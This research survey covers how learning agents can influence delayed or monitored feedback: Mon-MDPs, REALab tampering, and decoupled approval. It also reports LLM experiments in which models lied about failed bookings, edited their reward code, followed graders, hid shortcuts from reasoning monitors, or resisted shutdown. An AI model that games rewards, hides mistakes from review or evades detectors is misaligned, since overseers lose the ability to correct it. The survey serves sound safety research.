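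The wait is longer when the arms are closer together. With a gap of 0.04, the bound depends on when 99% of the feedback has arrived. If the share of feedback that never arrives is more than a quarter of the smallest gap, the delay term is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. In the ticket example, this happens if more than 7.5% of customers give up without giving feedback. Lancewicki and colleagues also proved a lower bound whose delay term differs from this one only by a factor of the gap and a logarithm, so no algorithm can do much better.

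The bias can also raise the observed success rate of one arm and lower that of another. Suppose half of the 90 satisfied customers in the careful group take two weeks to confirm. On day 10, careful closing then has 45 successes and 10 complaints, an observed success rate of 82%, while the rate for quick closing is still 100%.

Lancewicki and colleagues handle the bias by widening the learner's range of possible values for each arm. In the original example, the success rate of quick closing on day 10 could be anything from 60% to 100%, depending on the 40 missing replies. The success rate of careful closing is 90%, which falls within that range, so the learner should keep trying both methods. Their algorithm is a form of successive elimination, which chooses all remaining arms equally often and drops one only when its whole range lies below another's.

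Always choosing the most promising arm can greatly increase regret even when delays are unrelated to rewards. UCB, the standard algorithm of this kind, chooses the arm with the highest upper estimate. With a fixed delay of d rounds, it may keep choosing an inferior arm for d rounds before any feedback on that arm arrives, then do the same with the next. Lancewicki and colleagues proved that with K arms, UCB's extra regret from delay can grow as K × d, compared with d for successive elimination. For ten arms and a delay of 300 rounds, that is roughly 3,000 for UCB and 300 for successive elimination.

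### When the delay is the outcome

Sometimes the agent's task is to shorten or lengthen the delay itself. A company might score its support agent on how quickly customers' problems are resolved, or on how long customers go before writing again. In both cases, the score is final only when the wait ends.

*Delay as Payoff in MAB* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies multi-armed bandits (MAB) both when short delays are good and when long delays are good. Waiting gives the learner some information, since a customer who has not written for 12 days has a delay of at least 12 days. But this is only a lower limit, so shortening delays is easier to learn than lengthening them. Suppose three methods have fixed delays of 5, 20 and 30 days. If short delays are good, the best method's feedback arrives on day 5, and the other two are already known to be worse because their feedback has not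 arrived. If long delays are good, the two best methods look identical until day 20. The extra regret therefore scales with the best method's mean delay when short delays are good, and with the second-largest mean delay when long delays are good.

This advantage disappears when the learner generalises from one action to another. In a linear bandit, each action has n numerical features, and its expected loss is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. For a support agent, the features might include the length of a reply or the size of a refund. Feedback on one action helps the learner predict the losses of others. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) compares the extra regret from random delays in the two kinds of bandit. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

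| Relation between delay and loss | Ordinary bandit | Linear bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Largest mean delay of any action | Largest mean delay of any action |
| Delay depends on the loss | Largest mean delay of any action | √n × largest mean delay |
| Delay is proportional to the loss | Mean delay of the best action | Maximum possible delay |

With 100 features, the increase in the second row is tenfold. In the third row, a linear learner can suffer the full effect of the maximum delay even if the best action has no delay. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour attribute the difference to the shared weights, which limit how much a learner can gain from partial feedback.

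The first two rows are the same for ordinary bandits because the comparison uses mean delays, which fully include the late feedback. For quick closing, the median delay is zero but the mean is 12 days.

### Rewards that count even when unseen

In a longer task, unlike in a bandit, an agent's actions now can determine whether anyone sees its work later. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that receives its rewards from the owner or from sensors. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no penalty at the time, and it never will if the floor dries before the owner comes home.

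One could model this as an ordinary decision process with delayed reward, in which the penalty comes when the owner finds the wet floor. But then a robot that spills water only where the owner won't notice has done nothing wrong according to its objective. Parisi and colleagues instead split the model into two parts. The environment has the usual states, actions and rewards. The monitor has states, actions and rewards of its own, and determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward. At each step, the agent sees either a number or a blank, which they write as ⊥. Its objective is to maximise

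sum over t of γ^(t−1) × (environment reward + monitor reward)

This sum includes the true environment reward, whether or not the agent sees it. The monitor reward accounts for things like the penalty for asking for supervision. The monitor affects only what the agent sees, so a hidden loss still counts in the sum.

The flawed ticket from the previous section, where a repair costs 4, the mistake 10 and avoiding review 0.2, illustrates the difference. Without discounting, the totals depend on what the training process does with the blank:

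| Choice | True reward counted | Unseen reward scored as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the mistake | −4 | −4 |
| Close with the mistake, and a reviewer sees it | −10 | −10 |
| Leave the mistake where nobody reviews it | −10.2 | −0.2 |

Hiding the mistake is the worst choice under the true reward, but scoring the missing reward as zero makes it the best by a wide margin. Parisi and colleagues make the same point with an agent that moves between three states, A, B and C, and sees its rewards only when monitored. One of the rewards is −10, but an agent that treats missing rewards as a sign that all actions are equally good may conclude that going from B to A is as good as going from B to C.

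The error reverses when the unseen reward is positive, because unmonitored good work then seems worthless. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested this with a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a ten-by-ten grid. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one. It can ask for monitoring at any step, at a cost of 0.2, and otherwise sees no reward. The best policy is to water correctly and never ask, although the robot has to ask while it is learning. They trained three versions of the same neural network, ten times each:

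- The version that scored blanks as zero asked for monitoring all the time.
- The version that ignored steps with blanks asked only when it watered a plant.
- The version that estimated the missing rewards from those it had seen soon stopped asking, and performed best.

Ignoring blanks may seem the neutral choice, but Cursor did the same with invalid tool calls, and Composer learned to make more of them.

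### What the agent must be able to see

The third version of the plant-watering robot used a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action from the occasions on which the agent saw it. In its simplest form, this is a table of averages. The table has one entry for each environment state and action, regardless of the monitor's state, so what the agent learns about mistaken refunds under review also applies when nobody is looking. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in the published version of *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, list the conditions under which this method provably converges to an optimal policy:

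- The states and actions are few enough to list in a table (strictly, finite or countably infinite).
- Given unlimited exploration, the agent can visit every combination of environment state and monitor state again and again.
- For every environment state and action, the agent has some chance of seeing the reward.
- The monitor is truthful, meaning that it shows either the true reward or a blank.

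A truthful monitor can still mislead if it shows some outcomes more readily than others. Suppose quick closing earns 60 praises and 40 complaints, and the monitor shows all the praise but only half of the complaints. It never alters a reward, but the learner sees 60 successes out of 80, or 75%, when the true rate is 60%. The table of averages is right only if, for a given state and action, the chance of seeing a reward doesn't depend on how good the reward is. The same distinction separates the two bandit bounds.

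The second condition is also harder to meet than it looks, because the agent's own preferences can keep it from exploring. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the agent's starting point and a large coin at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. Many learning algorithms are optimistic, meaning that they assume untried actions are valuable until experience shows otherwise. An optimistic agent takes the small coin without seeing its value and therefore has no reason to revise its estimate. It continues to value both coins equally, so it keeps taking the nearer one and never presses the button.

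Such an agent remains unmonitored forever because being monitored carries a penalty and it doesn't know what it would learn. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling solve this by separating exploration from estimates of value. Their agent periodically seeks out the combination of state and action it has tried least, even if that looks like a bad choice. It does this less often as it gains experience. Similarly, an agent handling a support queue could send a few tickets of every kind for review, including those it thinks are not worth the reviewer's time.

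### Rewards that nobody can ever see

The third condition fails if even one reward can never be observed. The agent then cannot learn whether its policy is optimal, however much it explores. For example, a company may have no way of learning whether customers who never write back were satisfied.

In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) aim for the best policy under the worst case. Among the environments that would look the same to the agent, they pick the one in which each permanently invisible reward has its lowest possible value. The optimal policy for that environment is called minimax-optimal. In their illustration, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never see which. After enough attempts, it assumes that left leads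 to the snake and goes up, even if left actually leads to the chest.

Agents have difficulty telling permanently invisible rewards from ones that are merely hard to see. Pure optimism would make an agent try forever to observe the invisible ones, while pure pessimism would make it give up too early on the others. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm combines the two. It adds a bonus to rewards the agent has seen, which shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, and assumes the minimum for rewards it has never seen. A second copy of the exploration method alternates with the first to ensure that the agent tries often enough to observe each unseen reward. They proved that the number of steps this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, the first such guarantee for monitored processes. In more than four dozen test environments, the algorithm learned faster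 than the 2024 method of visiting the least-tried actions.

Scoring missing feedback as the lowest possible reward, instead of zero, reverses the incentive for an agent that might avoid review. If the lowest reward is −10, a ticket that nobody can review counts as −10 however well the agent handled it. The agent then has no reason to move its mistakes to such tickets, but it will also avoid good work that nobody can check.

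Neural networks offer a less drastic solution, since they can estimate an invisible reward from similar visible ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling found that this can produce nearly optimal policies even where no guarantee is possible under the table-based theory. But the network may also extend a reward to cases where it doesn't apply. To counter this, they train several reward models and update the policy using those that predict the worst results. This makes the agent more cautious where the models disagree, as they tend to in unfamiliar situations.

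### What a limit on delay guarantees

With a firm limit on how late feedback can be, some guarantees survive even if the worst news always comes last. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, proved one for a controller that decides how cautious an agent has to be. The controller has a caution level, λ. Above a certain threshold, λ̄, the agent always takes a safe default action, such as handing the ticket to a person, and this action is assumed to cause no loss. After each round, the controller receives a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the caution level:

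new λ = λ + η × (ℓ − α)

Here α is the average loss that the company is willing to tolerate, and η is the size of the adjustment. If every loss arrives within D rounds, then after round t (counting from 0)

average loss ≤ α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + D + 1] / (t + 1)

where λ₀ is the starting level. Compared with immediate feedback, the delay adds only D/(t + 1), which shrinks towards zero as the rounds go by.

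The proof uses the last round in which caution was below the threshold. Since then, the agent has taken only the default action, so it has caused no new losses. The total can therefore rise only from losses that the controller had not yet counted at that point, which come from that round and the D rounds before it. There are at most D + 1 of these losses, each no greater than 1. The proof requires no assumption about which losses arrive late, so the guarantee holds even if an agent delays its worst results for the full D rounds.

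The extra term can still remain large for a long time. With a limit of 30 days and a steady flow of tickets, it is about 30 divided by the number of days so far. The bound therefore allows 10 percentage points of additional loss after 300 days, and takes more than eight years to fall to 1 point. This is the worst case, so the actual loss may be much lower.

If the agent can lengthen delays without limit, the argument fails, because any number of losses may still be unreported when caution last falls below the threshold. Suppose α = 0.05 and the agent quickly closes 100 tickets, 40 of them unsuccessfully. If all the feedback arrived, the 40 failures would raise λ by 40 × 0.95η = 38η and the 60 successes would lower it by 60 × 0.05η = 3η, for a net increase of 35η. If the agent can postpone the complaints indefinitely, only the successes count. The controller then lowers λ by 3η and gives the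 agent more freedom, even though it fails 40% of the time.

This can happen even when every delay is finite. If the longest delay is always half the time elapsed so far, D/(t + 1) stays near one half instead of shrinking. The guarantee therefore requires a limit on delays that the agent cannot change, such as a fixed deadline for review.

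## Experiments in which agents could influence their own feedback

An agent might benefit from influencing its feedback, but only experiments can show whether it learns to do so in training. Researchers tested this first with agents in a simulated 3D world and later with language models. In most of the experiments below, the agent could change only the content of its feedback, and in none of them could a trained agent directly control when it was reviewed. The closest to a test of timing is a simulated booking service in which the customer rates the agent before finding out that the booking failed.

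### A model of corruptible feedback

The earlier experiments use a model called the corrupt feedback Markov decision process, which Kumar and colleagues built into a simulator, REALab. In a standard Markov decision process, the reward both defines the task and trains the agent. The corrupt feedback model separates these roles. The true reward measures how well the agent does the task, and the agent never sees it. It learns from feedback instead, which reaches it in four steps:

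1. In state S, the agent takes an action and submits a query K, such as "How good would it be to issue this refund?"
2. The supervisor answers with the true feedback, D = δ(S, K), where δ is a rule that the agent's designer chooses.
3. The action changes the state to S′.
4. The agent receives c(S′, K, D). The corruption function c describes how the new state alters the answer on its way to the agent.

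In ordinary reinforcement learning, the query is always the action the agent takes, and the feedback is the reward for that action. An action can therefore change the feedback used to evaluate it.

Some kinds of corruption make learning impossible for any algorithm. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) points out that if the corruption always replaces the supervisor's answer with the same constant, the agent learns nothing about what the supervisor wants. A support agent that kept every ticket open forever would also learn nothing about this.

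### Feedback stored in blocks

In REALab, the agent moves through rooms and collects apples. All its feedback passes through registers, which are physical objects in the same rooms. The usual register is a pair of blocks that stores a number as the distance between them along one axis. Pushing one block changes the feedback for a single step, while pushing the other changes all later feedback. A register represents a person who rates the agent, and moving its blocks represents changing that person's ratings or preferences.

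In the main task, small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor unlocks a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed by more than 10 from what the supervisor sent.

### Asking about one action while taking another

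Uesato and colleagues proposed a method called decoupled approval, which trains the agent on feedback about an action sampled separately from the one it takes. The feedback is the supervisor's approval, a score for how good an action is, including its later consequences. The agent can therefore use a discount factor of 0 and pick the action with the highest expected approval.

An approval gate offers similar protection. Suppose the agent describes each action to the supervisor, receives a score, and only then acts. The action can't corrupt its own score, because the score comes first. But the agent has to wait for the supervisor at every step. Decoupled approval removes the wait. In its policy-gradient version, each step of training works like this:

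1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws two actions independently from its current policy: an action a to take, and an action k to ask about.
3. It takes a, which leads to a new state s′.
4. It receives the supervisor's score for k, including any corruption that s′ adds.
5. Training adjusts the probability of k according to that score.

The last step changes the policy's weights, θ, by a small multiple, α, of the score:

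new θ = θ + α × score × ∇ log π(k | s)

The algorithm never trains on feedback about action a. If the agent tampers, it inflates the score of whichever action it is asking about, and that action is no more likely than usual to be tampering.

### Why an equal offset cancels

Suppose a support agent can help a customer, which earns an approval of 1, or tamper with the rating form, which earns 0 but adds 5 to whatever feedback follows. Ordinary training compares 1 for helping with 0 + 5 = 5 for tampering, so it favours tampering. With decoupled approval, the score depends on both the action taken and the action in the query:

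| Action taken | Score when asking about helping | Score when asking about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 6 | 5 |

Helping is ahead by 1 in both rows, so it is ahead by 1 on average, however often the agent tampers.

The general proof is short. If c is the amount that the new state adds to every score, the average update is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c) × ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

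The amount c depends on the action taken, and the agent draws k independently of that action, so the average of c ∇ log π(k | s) is the average of c times the average of ∇ log π(k | s). Since ∇ log π(k | s) equals ∇π(k | s) / π(k | s), averaging it over k cancels the denominator and leaves the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always 1. Only the first term remains, which is the update that uncorrupted approval would produce.

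In the example, suppose a single parameter sets the probability of helping through the logistic function, and that probability is currently 0.5. The gradient of the log probability is then 0.5 for helping and −0.5 for tampering. Ordinary training moves the parameter in proportion to 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 5 × 0.5 = −1, towards tampering. Under decoupled approval, the average offset is 2.5, so training moves the parameter in proportion to 0.5 × 3.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 2.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, towards helping, the same as it would without any tampering.

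The offset cancels only on average. When the agent tampers and also happens to ask about tampering, that one update reinforces tampering.

Drawing the two actions independently is not always enough. Uesato and colleagues also tested a Q-learning version on a problem with approvals of 1 and 0, where taking the worse action added 10 to the feedback. The learned values favoured the worse action at almost every step. This happened because the policy changes during training. In periods when it favours tampering, the agent tampers more and also asks about tampering more, so questions about tampering tend to coincide with inflated scores.

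The remedy is to divide the size of each update by the probability of asking that question. With this correction, the agent favoured the right action more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs, compared with 15% of runs without it and none when the agent asked about the action it was taking.

### Tampering rates in REALab

The table gives the results for the task with the locked door. The return is the average true score per episode.

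| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

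The agent with a secure channel had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate probably reflects accidental knocks. Decoupled approval with policy gradients had the same rate.

Most of the improvement came from approval alone, without decoupling. An agent that looks only one step ahead tampers with a register when its route to the apples happens to pass one, but it doesn't go out of its way to do so. Looking only one step ahead would probably help less in a ticket queue, where the agent has to decide when to close every ticket and so could delay review each time.

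The detector was a neural network that estimated the probability of tampering. Training penalized the agent in proportion to this estimate and ended the episode if the estimate rose above 0.5. The detector ended 98% of episodes for an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues warn that a designer who watches only the detector could mistake this evasion for success.

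Decoupling helps less when the supervisor recognises tampering. In another REALab task, the simulated supervisor gave low approval to tampering, and every approval-based agent tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. Decoupling is most useful against unanticipated tampering. In 1,000 small, randomly generated problems where the supervisor did not account for tampering, agents with decoupled approval succeeded every time, while agents with ordinary approval succeeded in 35%.

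These results have limits. Each figure for the 3D tasks averages only two training runs, although the differences are large. The approval came from a neural network that had learned from the true rewards, so it was accurate and available at each of roughly 100 million steps. People could give only a tiny fraction of that feedback, and they may find it hard to judge an action the agent didn't take, because they have to imagine its consequences. The agents also received a number at every step, so they could change its value but not when it arrived.

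### When the agent delays only bad feedback

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to all feedback. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only for questions about that same action. For example, an agent might persuade its supervisor that persuading supervisors is good practice. They suspect that decoupled approval still works if such actions are rare enough, but have not proved it.

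Selective delay also breaks the assumption. This is an inference from the proof, since the REALab experiments did not include delays. Consider first an agent that holds back all feedback equally. Let m be 1 if the feedback arrives before training and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that m depends on the action taken but not on the question. The average update is then

E[m] × E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)]

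If 40% of the feedback is missing, the update is 60% as large but points in the same direction, so the agent learns the same thing more slowly.

Now suppose the agent can hold back only serious complaints. The supervisor scores a slow but correct reply at −1 and a wrong refund at −5, and the training process counts missing feedback as 0. If the agent holds back 90% of serious complaints, wrong refunds average −0.5 and slow replies still average −1. Training then favours wrong refunds over slow replies, even though the agent draws its questions independently of its actions. This happens whenever the agent holds back more than 80% of serious complaints.

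If the supervisor tried to discourage this by giving a score of −5 to holding complaints back, the agent's holds would usually keep that score out of training too, because it is itself a serious complaint. Decoupled approval therefore protects against delays that affect all feedback alike, but it needs another safeguard against delays that depend on the verdict, such as a review date that the agent can't move.

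### From flattery to editing the reward

Language models can tamper in more varied ways, because they can write code and talk to the people who rate them. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) summarises an early experiment that tested whether small forms of cheating lead to larger ones. The researchers trained a model in a series of environments that each rewarded some form of cheating. In the first, the model could earn reward by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished tasks look finished. In the last environment, which the researchers never used for training, the model had access to a copy of its own training code and could rewrite the function that computed its reward.

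The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also hid what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials, where the same rate would have produced about 137, so the effect is real but small. Training the model to stop flattering users reduced the rate substantially, but not to zero. Training it to be harmless made no significant difference.

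The researchers made tampering more likely than it would normally be by deliberately rewarding dishonesty, telling the model it was in training, and giving it a private scratchpad for planning. They drew no conclusion about how often the models of the time would tamper in realistic use, and those models are now several generations old.

Rewriting the reward changes the content of feedback. Altering the checklist is closer to changing when feedback arrives, because a manager who follows up only on unfinished tasks would never return to one falsely marked complete. In the experiment, however, the false mark affected only the model's score, not any later inspection.

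### Praise before the failure comes to light

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a company trains a model on its users' ratings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training, and used language models to simulate the users. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, received a positive or negative rating for each conversation, and trained on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. The users asked for therapy-like support, advice on risky choices, views on political questions, or help with a booking.

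In the booking conversations, the agent used a tool that returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating when the agent mentioned it. Over a few rounds of training, the model learned three ways to avoid the bad rating:

- It told the user that the booking had succeeded.
- It cast doubt on the trip, for example by bringing up the weather at the destination.
- It carried on as if nothing had failed, for instance by asking for more details.

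The false confirmation works because the rating comes at the end of the chat, whereas a real traveller might not find out it was false until they reached the airport. Asking for more details resembles the clarifying questions that Composer, Cursor's coding model, learned to ask. The travel chats had only two turns, so delaying the bad news by one turn may be enough to keep it from affecting the rating.

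The experiment didn't vary when the rating was given. Measuring the effect of timing would require training one model on ratings from the end of the chat and another on ratings from after the travel date, with everything else the same. If only the second model reported the errors, the early rating would explain why the first didn't.

The model also learned to treat users differently. In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues made some users willing to reward harmful advice and gave them backgrounds that suggested they were easily led. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others suitable advice. Occasional checks would often miss this, because a reviewer who reads 20 random conversations has a 67% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no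 difference between the trained model and the original.

Two countermeasures had mixed results. Adding standard safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training examples, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The other countermeasure used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of their trips instead. Lying about a booking would bring late feedback, when the user tried to travel, whereas a user who had decided to stay at home might never have a reason to complain.

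The users were all simulated, and the vulnerable ones behaved as the researchers had designed them to. Similar behaviour also emerged in other models, with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, where delays would matter more, but training became unstable and the models were not significantly more harmful than those trained on one or two steps. They attribute this to a weak training method, so the result is limited evidence of how a better method would handle long delays.

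### How a model can shape its own preference data

Feedback can mislead training even when every rating is sound and arrives on time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model trains on those predictions. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) points out two weaknesses. The model under training writes the answers that people compare, and each comparison records which answer they preferred but not why.

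To demonstrate the problem, the researchers trained a model to answer prompts containing the words "can you" either well, using the word "AI", or poorly, without using it. They collected four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and kept the best and worst answer to each prompt. Only the better answer contained "AI" in 41% of these pairs, and only the worse one did in 0.12%. With human raters, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

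When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1, which served as a rater, preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. Training on its comparisons nevertheless raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%. Without any further training of the model that wrote the answers, sampling 16 answers to each prompt and keeping the one that the predictor scored highest raised the share from 20% to 60%. This selection method also amplified other planted habits, including promoting a brand and expressing a wish to continue existing.

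Several variations help locate the cause. When answers with and without "AI" were equally good, the word didn't spread. When answers with the word were only slightly better, picking the best of 16 raised its share from 11% to 33%. Replacing the predictor with one from an independent source didn't solve the problem, because the new predictor still gave higher scores to the better answers, which still contained "AI".

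More feedback corrected the habit, but slowly. Hahm and colleagues repeatedly collected new comparisons from the trained model, added them to the data, and trained again from the starting model. The word "AI" spread as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, so a company that released its model after the first or second round would have released a model with the habit. The spread largely stopped only in the fifth round, because by then both answers in most of the new pairs contained "AI", so the comparisons no longer favoured it. Answer quality also improved more slowly in that round.

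The researchers deliberately created the link between quality and the unwanted habit, and they leave open whether such links arise in normal training. The model could not influence when the comparisons took place, so this experiment covers only influence over the content of feedback.

### Models that follow their grader

During training, a model that follows its grader can look exactly like one that does what its developers want, because the grader usually rewards the same behaviour. Telling them apart requires changing what the model believes about its grader and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

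For the o3 experiments in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the reverse is true. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They used documents rather than a simple instruction because a capable model might recognise an instruction about graders as a test.

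| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The differences are more informative than the rates themselves. In the early version, both sets of documents made the model break fewer promises than before, and the researchers suspect that just reading about honesty caused this.

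The researchers also tested beliefs about trivial points of coding style, such as which kind of quotation mark a grader prefers. Across 14 evaluations, later versions again sided more with the grader on average. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, with no grader involved, the tendency to side with one of them changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions sided more with the grader simply because they absorbed the documents better.

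Another test used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and shifted the behaviour of a version trained to cheat on tests for reward by 86 points.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a possible reason why such tendencies grow. It models mathematically what makes a trait more common during training, and predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments. For example, following the grader earns reward on any graded task, unlike a trick that works only on refund tickets. Postponing review might spread for the same reason if many tasks share one review process, but this is untested.

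The o3 experiments varied only the model's beliefs about what the grader prefers, but the same method could test beliefs about timing. One copy of a model could learn from documents that graders read every transcript before setting the score, while another copy could learn that they read it only afterwards. If the second copy cut more corners, the model's good behaviour would depend partly on when it expects a review.

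### Penalising the sign that prompts a correction

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read or scan this text for signs of trouble. When a model takes a shortcut, such as making a test pass without fixing the program, its written reasoning often shows this, so a reviewer has reason to look more closely.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

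*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The 61% refers to the frequency of words associated with cheating. Over the same period, signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, words associated with cheating were about as frequent at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

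Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. At the start, the model would mention 89 of them and leave out 11. At the end, it would mention 80 and leave out 46. A reviewer who looks into every mention would handle slightly fewer cases and might conclude that the problem was shrinking, even though the number of unmentioned shortcuts had roughly quadrupled. This is only a rough estimate, because Google's 26% figure is for signs of cheating, not the number of shortcuts.

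Suppose a shortcut raises the model's reward by 3 relative to honest work, and mentioning the shortcut lowers it by 4. If the model takes the shortcut and mentions it, it earns 1 less than it would for honest work, but if it leaves out the mention, it earns 3 more. Training therefore reinforces attempts that take the shortcut and happen not to mention it in their reasoning.

The model in Google's run had no control over when its rewards arrived. But if a correction starts only when a reviewer notices a sign of trouble, removing the sign prevents the correction, much as keeping a ticket open prevents a review. A company could make the same mistake in a ticket queue by lowering an agent's score whenever the agent marks a reply as uncertain. The agent might become more careful, or it might stop marking replies and send uncertain ones straight to customers.

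Developers can avoid part of this problem by having the sign trigger a review instead of directly lowering the reward. But if reviews regularly lead to penalties in training, the incentive returns, because the model scores better when it avoids triggering one.

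## Training agents to be neutral about when they are stopped

Stopping an agent ends all its later reward, so the timing of a stop affects its total reward more than the timing of any other correction. Suppose the support agent receives a reward of 1 per day and its operator plans to stop it on day 10. If the agent could postpone the stop to day 30, it would receive 20 more, so without discounting, the policy that maximizes total reward would give up any amount less than 20 to postpone it.

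Some algorithms, such as Q-learning, ignore interruptions and so don't learn to influence when they are stopped. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) instead proposes training the agent to have no preference about when it is stopped, but still to prefer good work to bad.

### Preferences only between histories of the same length

Thornley uses "preference" purely for behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses that option when offered both, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. A history (Thornley's word is "trajectory") is the sequence of states and actions from the start of a run until the stop. The proposal is that agents should meet two conditions:

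- The agent has preferences between many pairs of histories of the same length.
- The agent has no preference between any two histories of different lengths.

Such a support agent prefers a ten-day run with 50 good replies to one with 40, but it chooses at random between either of those runs and a thirty-day run with 150.

Having no preference between the two runs is different from valuing them equally. If the agent valued the ten-day run with 40 replies as much as the thirty-day run, it would prefer the ten-day run with 50 replies to the thirty-day run. Any small improvement to one run would create a preference about length. Thornley cites two theorems showing that agents whose preferences work this way, called complete preferences, will rarely be neutral about when they stop. The proposal therefore requires incomplete preferences. Thornley's everyday example is someone who picks at random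 between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always picks mint with chips over plain mint.

### Why the agent would not pay to delay a stop

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between run lengths wouldn't also choose at random whether to resist a stop. Outside training, no action settles the length of the run. A competent agent assigns some probability to every length whatever it does, so resisting only makes some lengths more likely than others. Thornley compares this to a shop that gives away ice cream and spins a wheel to decide the flavour. A customer with no preference among the flavours wouldn't pay a dollar to bias the wheel.

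More exactly, suppose two options leave the same lengths possible. If one of them gives a better result at some length and no worse a result at any other, a neutral agent always chooses it, however the probabilities differ. Thornley illustrates this with an agent that only wants to make paperclips:

| Option | Total if stopped after step 1 | Total if stopped after step 2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
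| Allow the stop | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist the stop | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its expected total resists being stopped. A neutral agent compares the options at each length, finds that resisting results in one fewer paperclip at both, and allows the stop. The proposal is meant to produce this behaviour even in an agent like this one, whose goal nobody wanted. Thornley describes it as a third line of defence in case training fails to give an agent the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting.

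The comparison can't rank two options when one is better at one length and worse at another, as with an investment that pays off only if the run is long. Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, under which the agent adds up the expected results at each possible length and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose an agent can earn its user 1 dollar at step 1, or nothing at step 1 and 3 dollars at step 2. Adding the results for a one-step run and a two-step run gives 1 + 1 = 2 for the quick dollar and 0 + 3 = 3 for the investment, so the agent invests. In the paperclip example, the total is 4 for allowing the stop and 2 for the alternative, so the agent allows it.

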